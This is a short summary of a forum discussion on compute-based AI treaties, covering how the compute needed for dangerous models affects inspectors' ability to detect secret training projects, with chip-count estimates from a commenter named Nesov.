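The commenter backslashN considers Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP bad news for such agreements. One proposed regime, called Plan A, would make better algorithms public, assuming that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters sooner. Another commenter in the thread expects that secret projects would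 be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If a model like Fable 5 still takes 10^26 FLOP with the best methods of 2026, a secret project would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding them. At 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would be looking for 290 chips, and a treaty would have to track who owns chips as well as who reports a training run.
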